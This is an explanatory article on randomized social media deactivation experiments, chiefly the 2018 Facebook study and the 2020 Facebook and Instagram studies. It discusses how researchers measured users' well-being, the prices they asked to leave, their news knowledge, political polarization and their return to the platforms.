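# Social media deactivation experiments and the gap between continued use and welfare

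## What do "continued use" and "welfare" mean, and how does a deactivation experiment compare them?

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users of a social media platform to switch off their accounts for a set period, then compare them with users who kept theirs. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, the people who left reported feeling slightly better on average than the people who stayed, and most went back soon after the payments stopped. Researchers have since used the same method on Instagram and on AI assistants.

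Participants' return to Facebook is hard to reconcile with their improved mood after four weeks away. Going back may have been a mistake, or it may have been sensible because Facebook gives them something the surveys didn't measure. Deciding between these explanations requires distinguishing between using a product, enjoying it, valuing it and being better off for it, which researchers measure in different ways.

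### One user, six measures

Retention is the share of users who are still using a product after a given time. Someone who opens Facebook most evenings counts toward retention whether she came to see a cousin's wedding photographs or picked up her phone without thinking. The second case is habitual use, in which past use has made present use more likely and the user decides little each time. Economists call it habit formation when use today raises the desire for use tomorrow. Habits can be good or bad, so knowing that her evening scrolling is a habit doesn't tell us whether it benefits her.

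Momentary enjoyment is how she feels while using social media. If a text message at 9.40 p.m. asked her to rate her happiness at that moment from 1 to 10, she might be laughing at a video and answer 8. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) called the pleasure or pain of an episode its "experienced utility" and distinguished it from "decision utility", the weight someone gives an outcome when choosing. They also separated reports made during an episode from reports made afterwards, which memory systematically distorts.

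Subjective well-being is broader. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises statistical offices on well-being surveys, divides it into life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (feelings and moods) and eudaimonia (a sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things). Deactivation experiments concentrate on the first two, asking people about their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety, depression and loneliness. If a survey asks Dana at the end of the month how often she felt anxious over the past four weeks, she may well answer "often" because she loses sleep on the late evenings, and that answer is compatible with the 8.

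Dana's willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which she would give up Facebook for a stated time. She might require $80 for four weeks, mainly because the parents at her children's school arrange everything in a Facebook group. Economists use prices like hers to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Facebook charges Dana nothing, so the whole $80 counts as surplus.

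Finally, considered welfare is how well Dana is doing by the standards she would endorse if she knew the facts and had thought about them. If she could see a log of her evenings next to an accurate forecast of four weeks without Facebook, she might decide to keep the parents' group and drop the scrolling. Neither her logins nor her $80 would then be a good guide to what she would want.

This last idea has a precedent in philosophy, the "informed desire" account of well-being. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes it, the best life for a person is the one she would desire if she knew all the relevant non-evaluative facts. Philosophers use two cases to motivate the account. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. An addict would keep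 taking the drug and satisfy a strong desire every day, yet nobody has reason to start. In the other case, an orphan raised in a monastery may stay or become a cook or a gardener outside. He stays, having no conception of the alternatives. An adult who has never spent a month off social media is in a similar but milder position. The account has critics, and it is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a fully informed Dana would want.

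### When a choice is evidence of a benefit

Pleasure and pain are hard to measure and even harder to compare between people, but choices can be observed. Economists have therefore mostly inferred welfare from people's choices, assuming that people benefit from what they keep choosing.

Bernheim, an economist who works on how to judge welfare when people choose inconsistently, spells out the premises behind the default: each person is the best judge of her own well-being, stable and coherent preferences govern her judgments, and she seeks to benefit herself when she chooses. The default has practical appeal because it replaces a question that sounds like a matter of opinion, such as whether a woman he calls Norma is better off with a salad than a sandwich, with the factual question of which she would pick.

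For social media, the default holds only if users know what the product does to them. In Bernheim's illustration, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She prefers apples to pears, but she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas, which she likes best. Her taste in fruit is sound, but she is mistaken about what the box contains, so her choice of box is poor evidence of what is good for her. Opening an app resembles choosing a closed box, since Dana wants company or rest from it and has to guess how much of either she will get. She can also misjudge what she will want in the future. Projection bias is the tendency to expect future wants to resemble present ones, for example to expect to miss Facebook more than one will.

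Users must also be able to act on their plans. If Dana means to stay ten minutes but stays ninety every night, she has what economists call a self-control problem. Her logins don't show how long she meant to stay. Bernheim treats this as a conflict between two choices. A drinker who wishes she could stop would choose soda if she could commit beforehand, but wine when the moment comes. The analyst cannot simply assume that the later choice reflects what she really wants.

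The remaining assumption is that users do not affect each other. Dana needs the parents' group because the other parents are in it. If they all moved elsewhere, her $80 might fall to almost nothing. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues point out that standard measures of consumer surplus take everyone else's use as given, so they leave out non-user externalities, the harm that other people's use does to someone who stays away, such as being left out. Part of Dana's $80 may be the value of avoiding a harm that the platform's popularity created.

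Survey answers are not by default a better guide to welfare than choices. Bernheim argues for keeping choice as the foundation, provided the chooser understood the options. Suppose Norma says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but drinks soda because she has to drive home. Her answer about happiness was honest, but it left out something else she cares about. Likewise, a month without Facebook could leave Dana calmer but worse off by her own standards if she missed the notice about the school trip. A gap between the effect on people's mood and the price they put on access is a reason to suspect a mistake, but showing one takes further evidence.

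### The steps of a deactivation experiment

A deactivation experiment randomly assigns who leaves social media, so the two groups differ beforehand only by chance. Comparing heavy users with light ones could mislead, because loneliness or anxiety may lead people to use social media more.

Researchers first recruit participants, usually on the platform itself. An advertisement that mentioned quitting would attract people who already wanted to quit, so Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, advertised their Facebook experiment as a study of internet browsing. They admitted only people who reported using Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. Recruits then fill in a first survey so that the researchers can later adjust for each person's starting point.

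Next, the researchers ask how much money each person would need to leave the platform, then make a random offer. In the design that Allcott and Braghieri's team used, nearly everyone received either a high offer or an offer of zero. The comparison includes only people who had asked for less than the high offer. Those who received the high offer leave and collect the money, while those who received zero stay and form the control group. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about people who value the platform at more than the high offer.

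Then comes checking. A Facebook profile has a public address that returns a live page only while the account is active, so a program can test it several times a day and email anyone who has slipped back. Some people slip anyway, and a few in the control group leave of their own accord. Researchers correct for this by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in time spent deactivated:

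effect of deactivation = (average outcome in treatment − average outcome in control) ÷ (share of time off in treatment − share of time off in control)

If the offer of payment raised the share of time spent off social media by 0.9 and a mood score by 0.09, the estimated effect of being off the whole time would be 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.1 on the mood score. This estimate applies to people who left because of the payment.

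At the end, both groups answer the same questions again. Some questions cover the past four weeks as a whole, and researchers may also text people during the experiment to ask how they feel at that moment. After the payments stop, the researchers keep checking accounts to see who returns, and may ask for a price again. The experiment yields a measure of later use, a price and survey answers for the same people. Researchers have to infer considered welfare from these three results together, because the experiment does not measure it directly. The experiment also removes only scattered individuals from the network, so it cannot show what would happen if all of Dana's friends left with her.

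Control groups often deactivate too, for a day or a week. In the 2018 experiment, both groups deactivated for 24 hours. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 study that paid the control group $25 for one week off and the treatment group $150 for six. Having everyone deactivate gives both groups the sense of being in a study about quitting, which reduces the risk of a demand effect, in which people change their survey answers because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. It also keeps dropout similar, since people unwilling to deactivate at all are likely to drop out of either group, and it evens out any side effects of the procedure itself. When asked to name a price for staying off longer, people who must deactivate for a day regardless will consider only the weeks of lost access,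 not the nuisance of switching the account off. The drawback is that the experiment then estimates only the effect of the additional weeks.

### How to get an honest price

If researchers paid Dana whatever she asked, she would ask for more than $80. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, published in 1964, removes this incentive because her stated price does not set the amount she is paid. Dana states the smallest payment she would accept to leave Facebook. A computer has drawn an offer that she cannot see. If the offer is above her price, she leaves Facebook and receives the offer. If it is below, she keeps her account and gets nothing.

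Suppose she truthfully says $80. If the offer is $102, she leaves and receives the full $102, $22 more than she needed. If the offer is $60, she stays, which is better for her because $60 would not have made up for the loss.

If she exaggerates and says $110, the offer is still $102, and she misses a deal that would have left her $22 better off. If she says $50, she has to accept the $60 offer and give up something worth $80 to her, which leaves her $20 worse off. In general, if her true price is *v*, her stated price *b* and the offer *p*, she gains *p* − *v* when *p* is greater than *b* and nothing otherwise. She wants the deal to go through exactly when *p* exceeds *v*, and stating *b* = *v* achieves that whatever offer the computer draws.

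The argument holds only if deactivation is enforced. If Dana could accept $60 and then log back in, she would lose nothing by understating the amount she needs to deactivate. In the 2018 experiment, Allcott and colleagues therefore paid a separate $15 completion payment only to participants who stayed deactivated.

Psychology also affects the prices people ask. In an experiment reported in *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2026) fixed the value of what participants were selling and found that raising the top of the offer range raised the average price they asked, although in theory the range should make no difference. The 2018 team had kept its range secret, partly because earlier studies pointed to the same weakness. Prices from this method are best read as approximate. Even an honest price depends on the seller's expectations,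 so if Dana overestimates how much she will miss Facebook, her price will be too high.

### What an effect of 0.1 SD looks like

Surveys use different scales, so researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. In the 2020 study, people said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 ("never") to 4 ("all of the time"). They reversed the scores for depression and anxiety so that higher always meant better. They then subtracted the control group's average from each score and divided by the control group's SD. Finally, they averaged the three scores and rescaled the result in the same way, so a difference of 1 on the index is one SD.

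The 2018 experiment measured happiness on a scale from 1 to 7, where one SD was about 1.5 points. An effect of 0.1 SD is therefore about 0.15 points, the same average change as if 15 in every 100 people moved up one point and the rest stayed the same. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect this size would move a person from the middle of the control group to about the 54th percentile. Someone given only the happiness scores of two people, one of whom had left Facebook, would correctly guess which one about 53 times in 100.

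Few things move these scores much, so an effect of 0.1 SD is less negligible than it sounds. Allcott and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 39 trials of psychological programmes, including self-help and individual therapy. The average gains were 0.34 SD in subjective well-being and 0.23 SD in depression, so 0.1 SD is between a quarter and a half as large. In their own sample, college graduates scored 0.23 SD higher than other people of similar income, age and background. An extra $10,000 of income was associated with only 0.027 SD, which would make 0.1 SD equivalent to some $37,000 a year. This conversion overstates the effect, because it mostly reflects how weakly reported happiness is related to income.

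An average gain of 0.1 SD could mean that everyone feels slightly better, or that one person in ten gains a full SD while the rest gain nothing. The difference matters to a user deciding whether to leave. Effects this small are also hard to detect. An experiment that simply compares final scores needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Adjusting for answers to the first survey can reduce that number.

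## What happened when Facebook users were paid to leave for four weeks in 2018?

Allcott and colleagues paid 580 people to leave Facebook for the four weeks ending just after the US midterm elections of November 2018, and compared them with 1,081 people who stayed. Earlier experiments had little chance of detecting an effect near 0.1 standard deviations. Of the twelve previous randomized studies of Facebook that the team lists, ten had fewer than 300 participants and some lasted only minutes. In one, 63 students looked at either their own profile page or a mirror for three minutes before researchers measured their self-esteem.

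### Who took part

Between 24 September and 3 October, about 1.9 million Facebook users saw the team's advertisement, which promised $30 in gift cards. About 32,000 clicked on it, 17,335 of those met the entry conditions, and 7,455 of those consented to take part. Of these, 3,910 finished the first survey and agreed to switch off their accounts for two separate days. The researchers then dropped 1,013 people for careless answers or unusable data, such as an invalid profile address, leaving 2,897. A computer assigned each of them an offer before anyone had named a price for leaving Facebook, and balanced the groups by age, party, and how much and how people used Facebook.

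On 11 October, 2,743 people named the lowest payment they would accept to stay off Facebook for four weeks. About a third were then offered $102, and nearly all the rest were offered nothing. The team chose $102 because a pilot study suggested that many people would ask for exactly $100. 61 percent asked for less than $102, and all the results on mood, knowledge and later use come from them.

The participants differed from typical Facebook users. Half were under 30, compared with about a quarter of American users, and half had finished college, compared with a third. Democrats outnumbered Republicans three to one. Participants reported spending 75 minutes a day on Facebook, while the average user spent roughly 45. The researchers compared the effects on over-represented and under-represented groups and found no systematic difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison couldn't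 account for differences the survey didn't measure.

Participants could keep using Messenger, Facebook's chat service, for private conversations. The accounts of people paid to leave were checked about four times a day and were inactive 90 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in the control group. Most of the remaining activity came from a few people who had changed their minds. Others came back by accident, for instance by logging into another app with their Facebook password or by overlooking a default setting that reactivates an account after seven days.

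Less than 2 percent of each group failed to finish the final survey on 8 November (7 of the 580 people in the treatment group and 17 of the 1,081 in the control group). The low dropout matters because if people who hated being without Facebook had quit the study, those remaining would have looked happier than the whole group was.

The team also registered its list of outcomes and method of analysis on 12 October, the last day before the two groups could begin to differ, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) later published the data, code and survey questions in *Replication Archive for: The Welfare Effects of Social Media*.

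### Where the hour went

At the end of the four weeks, the control group reported having spent an average of 60 minutes a day on Facebook, while those who left spent almost none. Those who left also reported spending less time than the control group on other social media, such as Instagram and Twitter (by 0.27 SD), and on other online activities (by 0.14 SD). One possible reason is that people who don't pick up their phones to check Facebook also don't follow its links to other sites. Part of the drop may also be a side effect of the experiment, since participants knew that logging into apps such as Spotify or Tinder through Facebook would reactivate their accounts.

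Participants spent the freed time on offline activities, many of them solitary. Watching television alone rose by 0.17 SD, and other time alone away from screens, such as cooking, reading or exercising, rose by 0.25 SD. Time with friends and family rose by 0.16 SD. Participants rated each activity against what was typical for them, from "a lot less" to "a lot more", so the answers can't be converted into minutes.

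The evidence is mixed on whether Facebook kept people from seeing each other. People who left took part in slightly more of eight listed offline activities, with the largest increases in going out to dinner, getting together with friends and spending time with parents. But when the researchers gave everyone a minute to list the friends they had met in person the previous week, people who left named about as many as people who stayed. An index combining all the measures of social contact rose by only 0.05 SD, which could easily be due to chance.

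### News and politics

People who left Facebook did not replace the news they had been getting there. They also got less news from other social media, and did not get detectably more from newspapers, radio or television. Their total news time fell by 8 minutes a day, or 15 percent of the control group's 52 minutes.

People who left Facebook knew slightly less about current events. The researchers gave everyone ten statements about the previous four weeks and asked which were true. One true statement was that Attorney General Jeff Sessions had resigned at President Trump's request, and one false statement was that Jair Bolsonaro had won the presidency of Argentina, when he had won in Brazil. A correct answer earned one point and "unsure" earned half a point. The control group averaged 7.26 out of 10, and leaving Facebook lowered the score by 0.14, equivalent to one person in seven getting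 one more answer wrong. An index that combined the quiz with time spent on news and attention to politics fell by 0.19 standard deviations.

Leaving Facebook did not make people better at recognizing false news. Those who left and those who stayed scored about the same on five widely circulated false stories, such as a report that a Russian activist had poured bleach on men taking up too much room on trains. If anything, those who left were more often unsure about the stories and less often certain they were false. Allcott and colleagues suggest that Facebook may spread corrections along with the stories, but the differences were too small to establish that.

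Turnout in the elections did not change detectably either. Among people who had left Facebook, it was about three percentage points higher according to official voting records and three points lower according to participants' own accounts, but neither difference was statistically significant. The self-reports may be unreliable, since 43 percent of the nonvoters whom the team could match to a single voting record said they had voted.

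Political polarization fell by 0.16 SD on an index of seven measures. Most of the drop came from a question about how often participants recalled seeing news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Among people who left Facebook, the balance shifted away from their own party by 0.20 SD. This measure reflects exposure to news, and someone who sees less news of every kind may report a smaller difference between the parties without having changed her mind. Without this measure, the effect on the index shrank to 0.07 SD and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

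Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on policy moved closer together. On nine questions about subjects such as immigration, gun laws and policing, the average Democrat and the average Republican were 1.47 SD apart in the control group and 1.35 SD apart among people who left, a difference of about 8 percent. Participants also rated how warm or cold they felt towards each party. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 0.06 SD, too little to distinguish from chance.

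For scale, the team compared the 0.16 SD effect with the rise in American polarization between 1996 and 2016, which was 0.38 SD on a different index. The effect was about 42 percent as large as the rise, but the researchers caution against concluding that Facebook caused 42 percent of it. The experiment measured the effect of four weeks without Facebook in one autumn, not the effect of Facebook over its whole history. The two indices also share only one measure, the gap in warmth towards the parties, on which the experiment found no significant effect.

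These results make it harder to judge leaving Facebook by mood alone. A user who wants to be well informed before she votes could reasonably count the lost news against leaving, even if she felt better without Facebook.

### A small improvement in mood

The index of subjective well-being rose by 0.09 SD, with a margin of error from roughly 0.01 to 0.17. The online appendix by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues gives the result for each question. In the table, a positive number means that people who left were better off. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if leaving had no effect.

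| Measure | Scale | Effect in points | Effect in SD | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 3 to 21 | 0.56 | 0.12 | below 0.01 |
| Less anxious | 1 to 4 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Less depressed | 1 to 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Happiness | 1 to 7 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Less bored | 1 to 4 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Less lonely | 3 to 9 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Absorbed in something worthwhile | 1 to 4 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.82 |
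| Happiness right now, by text message | 1 to 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Positive emotion in the last ten minutes, by text message | share of replies | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Not lonely right now, by text message | 1 to 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Life satisfaction is the sum of three answers on seven-point scales, so a gain of 0.56 is equivalent to just over half the people moving up one point on one question. This is the most secure of the individual results. Testing dozens of outcomes will produce some "significant" results by luck, and after a correction for this, the effect on life satisfaction remains clear, while those on anxiety, depression and happiness are close to the borderline. Loneliness barely changed, although one of the main worries about social media is that it isolates people.

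None of the text-message measures changed significantly. Participants received a text each day and answered 92 percent of them, so a shortage of replies is not the reason. The estimate for happiness by text was 0.06 SD, with a margin of error from about −0.03 to 0.15, so it is compatible with the 0.08 SD from the survey. The surveys may also have measured something that a rating of the present moment misses, since being satisfied with the past month is a judgement about one's life as well as a feeling. Or people may have remembered the month as better than it had felt, perhaps because they expected a break from Facebook to do them good.

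An improvement of 0.09 SD is 25 to 40 percent of the average benefit in the 39 trials of psychological programmes, depending on whether it is compared with their effect on well-being or on depression. As a treatment, leaving Facebook would require no therapist and would free an hour a day. The percentages are only a rough guide because the trials and the Facebook experiment used different questions and participants.

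When the first version of the paper came out in January 2019, Facebook called it "one study of many" in a statement carried by The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper. The company also quoted the paper's remarks on the benefits users get from the platform, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford-NYU study finds emotional and social benefits of disengaging from Facebook*. Ethan Kross, a psychologist who had studied Facebook and mood, thought it was too early for firm conclusions. In *This Is Your Brain Off Facebook*, a New York Times article, he pointed to two smaller randomized studies in which restricting social media had improved people's moods, and called for research into how and when social media affects mood. A much larger experiment in 2020, also by Allcott and colleagues, found a smaller gain from leaving Facebook, 0.06 SD.

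### Why heavy users look worse off than the experiment implies

Much of the alarm about social media rests on surveys in which heavy users report lower well-being than light users. Allcott and colleagues made the same comparison among their own participants, using answers from before the experiment began. Each extra hour of Facebook a day was associated with well-being 0.23 SD lower. Deactivation, which cut Facebook use by an hour a day, raised well-being by only 0.09 SD. Both figures come from the same people and the same questions, so differences between studies cannot explain the gap.

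Part of the gap between the correlation and the experimental result could exist because loneliness leads people to use Facebook, in which case closing their accounts would not cure the loneliness. Income could also contribute if people with low incomes use Facebook more and feel worse for unrelated reasons. When the researchers adjusted for income, education, age, sex, race and political party, the correlation shrank but remained well above the experimental result. This adjustment can only remove the influence of things that the survey asked about, and it does not correct for low mood causing people to use Facebook.

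Another explanation, less favorable to Facebook, is that years of use may do harm that takes longer than four weeks to fade. The correlation would then reflect damage that a short experiment misses. The researchers doubt this because the effects measured by text message did not grow from week to week and were, if anything, largest in the first week. This is rather weak evidence, because those effects were not significant in any week. The estimates were imprecise enough that they could hide a gradual improvement, so the experiment cannot show what a year away would do.

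### Who gained most

The average effect was 0.09 SD, but participants described very different experiences. One person felt less stressed and less attached to the phone, and had expected to miss other people's daily news but "really didn't miss it at all". Another went back to reading books and playing the piano. But a self-described introvert who relied on Facebook for company "felt very cut off", and others minded being unable to post about family birthdays or take part in online groups.

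The researchers found it difficult to predict who would benefit. Heavy users did not gain consistently more than light users, which is surprising if time on Facebook causes the harm. The researchers suspect that people report their own use too inaccurately for a reliable comparison. People who mostly posted and commented also had similar gains to those who mostly scrolled, although several earlier studies had suggested that passive scrolling is the harmful kind of use. Among people who had asked for less than $102 to leave Facebook, those with higher and lower prices had similar gains in well-being. Allcott and colleagues take this as some evidence that people who wanted more than $102, and so were not part of the comparison, would have responded similarly.

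The researchers also tested whether each of 13 characteristics measured before the experiment, such as age, income and initial mood, changed the effect of leaving on six outcomes. Leaving did more for the well-being of people who had initially been less happy and had less contact with others offline, and these people were also heavier users of Facebook. If this is right, those who use Facebook most are often those whom it serves worst, and time spent on it would be a particularly misleading sign of benefit. But about four of the 78 separate tests would reach the 5 percent threshold by chance alone, so the pattern needs confirming in other data. It is also hard to reconcile with the experience of the introvert who felt cut off.

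The same search suggested that people have some idea of whether leaving will suit them. Those who thought well of Facebook at the start were less likely to cut back afterwards and less likely to think the break had been good for them.

### Did participants say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear?

Participants can't be kept from knowing that they were paid to leave Facebook, so the final survey checked for demand effects by asking whether they thought the researchers had an agenda. In both groups, 62 percent saw no agenda or were unsure, and 35 percent thought the researchers wanted to show that Facebook is bad for people. Because the groups had the same suspicions, these could create a false effect only if participants also adjusted their answers to fit their group. For example, someone who had left might exaggerate how well the month had gone.

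The researchers tested for this by estimating the effects separately for the 35 percent and for everyone else. If suspicious participants had been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, the benefits of leaving should have been larger among them. The effects on mood, knowledge, polarization and later use did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the differences had no consistent direction.

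This counts against a large demand effect but cannot exclude a small one. Judging from the margin of error for the whole sample, the test was likely to detect a difference in well-being between the two groups only if it was about 0.17 SD or more, nearly twice the entire effect of deactivation. The measures that aren't self-reported provide a separate check, but they cover later behaviour, not mood.

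### Most people went back

At the end of the experiment, both groups planned to use Facebook less. The control group, which had been off Facebook for only a day, planned to cut its use by 22 percent, and the four-week group planned to cut its use by about 21 percentage points more.

But most people soon returned to Facebook. A week after the experiment, 11 percent of those who had been paid to leave were still off the site, compared with 3 percent of the control group. After nine weeks, the figures were 5 percent and 2.5 percent. The month away made people feel better but had almost no lasting effect on whether they kept an active account.

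But having an account is a poor measure of how much someone uses it. In a survey in early December, people who had been away reported spending 12 fewer minutes a day on Facebook's phone app than the control group, which averaged 53 minutes. This 23 percent reduction was close to what they had planned.

There is reason to doubt that figure, because only iPhone owners reported the time their phones had recorded, while everyone else estimated it. Among the 526 iPhone owners, Allcott and colleagues found a reduction of only 3.4 minutes out of 42, or 8 percent, which was not statistically significant. People who had resolved to cut back may have overestimated how far they had succeeded, or iPhone owners may have changed less than others. With so few iPhone owners, the margin of error runs from a cut of about 9 minutes a day to an increase of about 2, so the logged data are consistent with both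 no change and a reduction of a fifth.

Other behaviour points to a modest fall in demand. Twelve days after the experiment, the researchers emailed everyone links to tools for limiting social media use. About 9 percent of the control group clicked on one, and time away from Facebook raised this share by around 4 percentage points. The amount people asked to be paid for another month away also fell somewhat. These changes could come from a weakened habit or from discovering that life without Facebook is better than expected.

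About 80 percent of the people who left for four weeks said that leaving had been good for them, and their most common answer was the most positive one available. The control group's most common answer was neutral, but they were judging a single day away, so the difference between the groups is hard to interpret. Those who left for four weeks had also earned $102, which may have influenced their view of the month.

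Before the experiment, two-thirds of participants agreed that people who spent less time on Facebook would soon realise that they didn't miss it. Afterwards both groups still tended to agree, but four weeks away had made those who left slightly more inclined than the control group to think that people would miss it. They also gave Facebook more credit for helping people follow the news, and they rated it no worse for themselves than the control group did.

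These answers are consistent if people wanted less Facebook rather than none. In December, the researchers asked participants how their use had changed. Phrases meaning "no change" appeared in 19 percent of the control group's replies and 7 percent of the replies from people who had been away. Some of those who had been away had deleted the app from their phones and now used Facebook only on a computer. Others skipped the news feed and went straight to their groups.

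Baym, Wagman and Persaud, in *Mindfully Scrolling*, analysed participants' written answers and found that many described becoming aware of how automatically they had been opening Facebook and how it made them feel. The researchers doubt that this awareness is enough. They call Facebook a "landscape trap", meaning that it has altered daily life so much that one person's better habits cannot undo the problems it creates. Returning users can learn to avoid the parts of Facebook they dislike but cannot change the platform itself.

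## Did the results hold among 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users in 2020?

The 0.09 SD gain in mood found in the 2018 experiment was an imprecise estimate. Before the November 2020 presidential election, two members of the 2018 team, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, repeated the experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and ran a parallel one with 15,585 Instagram users. They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms.

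Allcott and colleagues published the results on mood in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in November 2026. People who deactivated Facebook for the six weeks before the election scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who deactivated it for only the first week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041 SD.

### How the two experiments worked

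Meta placed invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. Those who clicked saw a list of weekly payments and ticked each one they would accept to give up their account. Only people willing to leave for $25 a week could take part. This is nearly the same weekly rate as the 2018 offer, so the results again leave out people who would have wanted more money to leave.

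Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited ended up in the study. Conservatives made up 25 percent of the Facebook sample but 45 percent of Facebook users. The researchers gave under-represented groups more weight to correct for this, but weighting cannot correct for traits they did not measure, such as an existing wish to quit.

After a first survey, researchers randomly assigned 27 percent of participants to spend six weeks away for $150 and the rest, the control group, to spend one week away for $25. Meta switched off everyone's account in late September. It restored the control group's accounts on 30 September and the others on 4 November, the day after the election. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five extra weeks away. Everyone could keep using Messenger and WhatsApp.

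According to Meta's records, about 90 percent of the control group used the platform on a typical day during those five weeks, compared with 15 to 20 percent of the people being paid to stay off it. As in 2018, the researchers scaled up the differences between the groups to estimate the effect of staying off completely.

The final survey was mostly about politics and had only three questions on mood: how much of the time over the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed and anxious. It did not cover loneliness or life satisfaction, the outcome with the most secure result in the 2018 experiment. In a European survey with nearly the same three questions, an index of the three had a correlation of 0.77 with a broader index that included life satisfaction. A longer questionnaire might therefore have given similar results, but the 2020 data cannot directly confirm the 2018 finding on life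 satisfaction.

### Meta's part in the research

Meta, then called Facebook, had a stake in the answer. When it announced the partnership in August 2020 (Facebook, 2020), two outside professors, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic side and had picked the other academics. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics. The team registered its analysis plan in advance, and Allcott and Gentzkow had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could read the papers before publication but could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information. It requested none for the paper on mood.

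*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, covers the political results. It discloses that several of the academics, including Gentzkow, have had financial ties to Meta, a category that included grants, consulting fees and stock ownership.

The project also had an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, with access to its meetings and documents. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called the studies trustworthy but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and not a model for future collaborations. His criticism gives little reason to doubt the figures, but it does raise the concern that a company might not permit outsiders to study some questions.

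### A smaller gain than in 2018

The table compares the effects on mood in the three experiments, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that people who left were better off.

| Measure | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Less depressed | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Less anxious | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Overall index | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

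The overall index for 2018 also includes life satisfaction, loneliness and other measures. All the estimates have the same sign, and the 2020 Facebook effect is well within the 2018 margin of error. The larger experiment narrows the range to about 0.03 to 0.09 SD. An effect of zero, or one much larger than the 2018 estimate, is now very unlikely, at least for people like these participants in the weeks before an election.

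Of the three feelings, anxiety improved the most in 2018 but the least in 2020. The difference may be due to chance, because the 2018 estimates for single questions are imprecise.

For Facebook, the overall effect has a p-value below 0.001 and remains significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The Instagram result is less certain. Its p-value of 0.016 would normally count as significant, but the researchers had listed 61 outcomes in advance, most of them political, and had promised to correct for testing so many. The corrected figure is 0.14, which means that if they accepted every result at least this strong, they should expect about 14 percent of those results to be flukes, above the 5 percent limit they had set.

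The researchers report results with and without the correction for testing dozens of questions about politics, because a reader who cares only about mood could reasonably object to it. By their own rule, though, the Instagram effect is only suggestive. The data also don't show that leaving Facebook helps more than leaving Instagram, because the 0.019 SD gap between the two estimates is smaller than its margin of error.

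The Instagram estimate also depends on which users are included. The plan restricted the main analysis to people who used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. When Allcott and colleagues added lighter users in an appendix, the Instagram effect rose to 0.069 SD and the Facebook effect fell slightly, to 0.053 SD. The Instagram increase is odd because lighter users had less to give up, and it is another reason to treat the exact size of the effect with caution.

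### How much better people felt

All these effects are small. The average change across the three questions and both platforms was 0.038 of a step on the original five-step scale, equivalent to about 4 people in 100 moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

Allcott and colleagues also compare the effects with a pooled analysis of 419 trials of psychological programmes such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, which improved well-being by 0.27 SD on average:

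Facebook: 0.060 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 22 percent of the average programme

Instagram: 0.041 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 15 percent of the average programme

The working paper of April 2025 swaps these two percentages, as does Northeastern University's press page, *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*. Anyone who relied on either would conclude that leaving Instagram had the larger effect. Allcott and Gentzkow's newspaper article of the same month, *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?* (2025), avoids the problem by describing both effects as about one-fifth of the average programme's effect.

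The people paid to leave Facebook happened to start with slightly worse mood than the control group, by 0.05 SD. This imbalance would have made leaving look less helpful than it was, so the researchers adjusted for each person's starting mood.

Dropout was also uneven. About 91 percent of the people paid to leave Facebook for six weeks finished the final survey, compared with 89 percent of the control group, and the Instagram experiment had a similar gap. In the worst case, where the extra respondents were all the happiest people in their group, the Facebook gain would shrink almost to zero and the Instagram gain would disappear. When the researchers instead equalized response rates by dropping the last people to respond, the estimates hardly changed.

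### Was it the election?

The weeks before the 2020 election were tense. The control groups' mood was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse in the final survey than in September or December. Democrats accounted for the drop, while Republicans' mood improved slightly. Perhaps leaving Facebook helped only because it spared people the campaign. If so, the effect would be smaller outside an election season.

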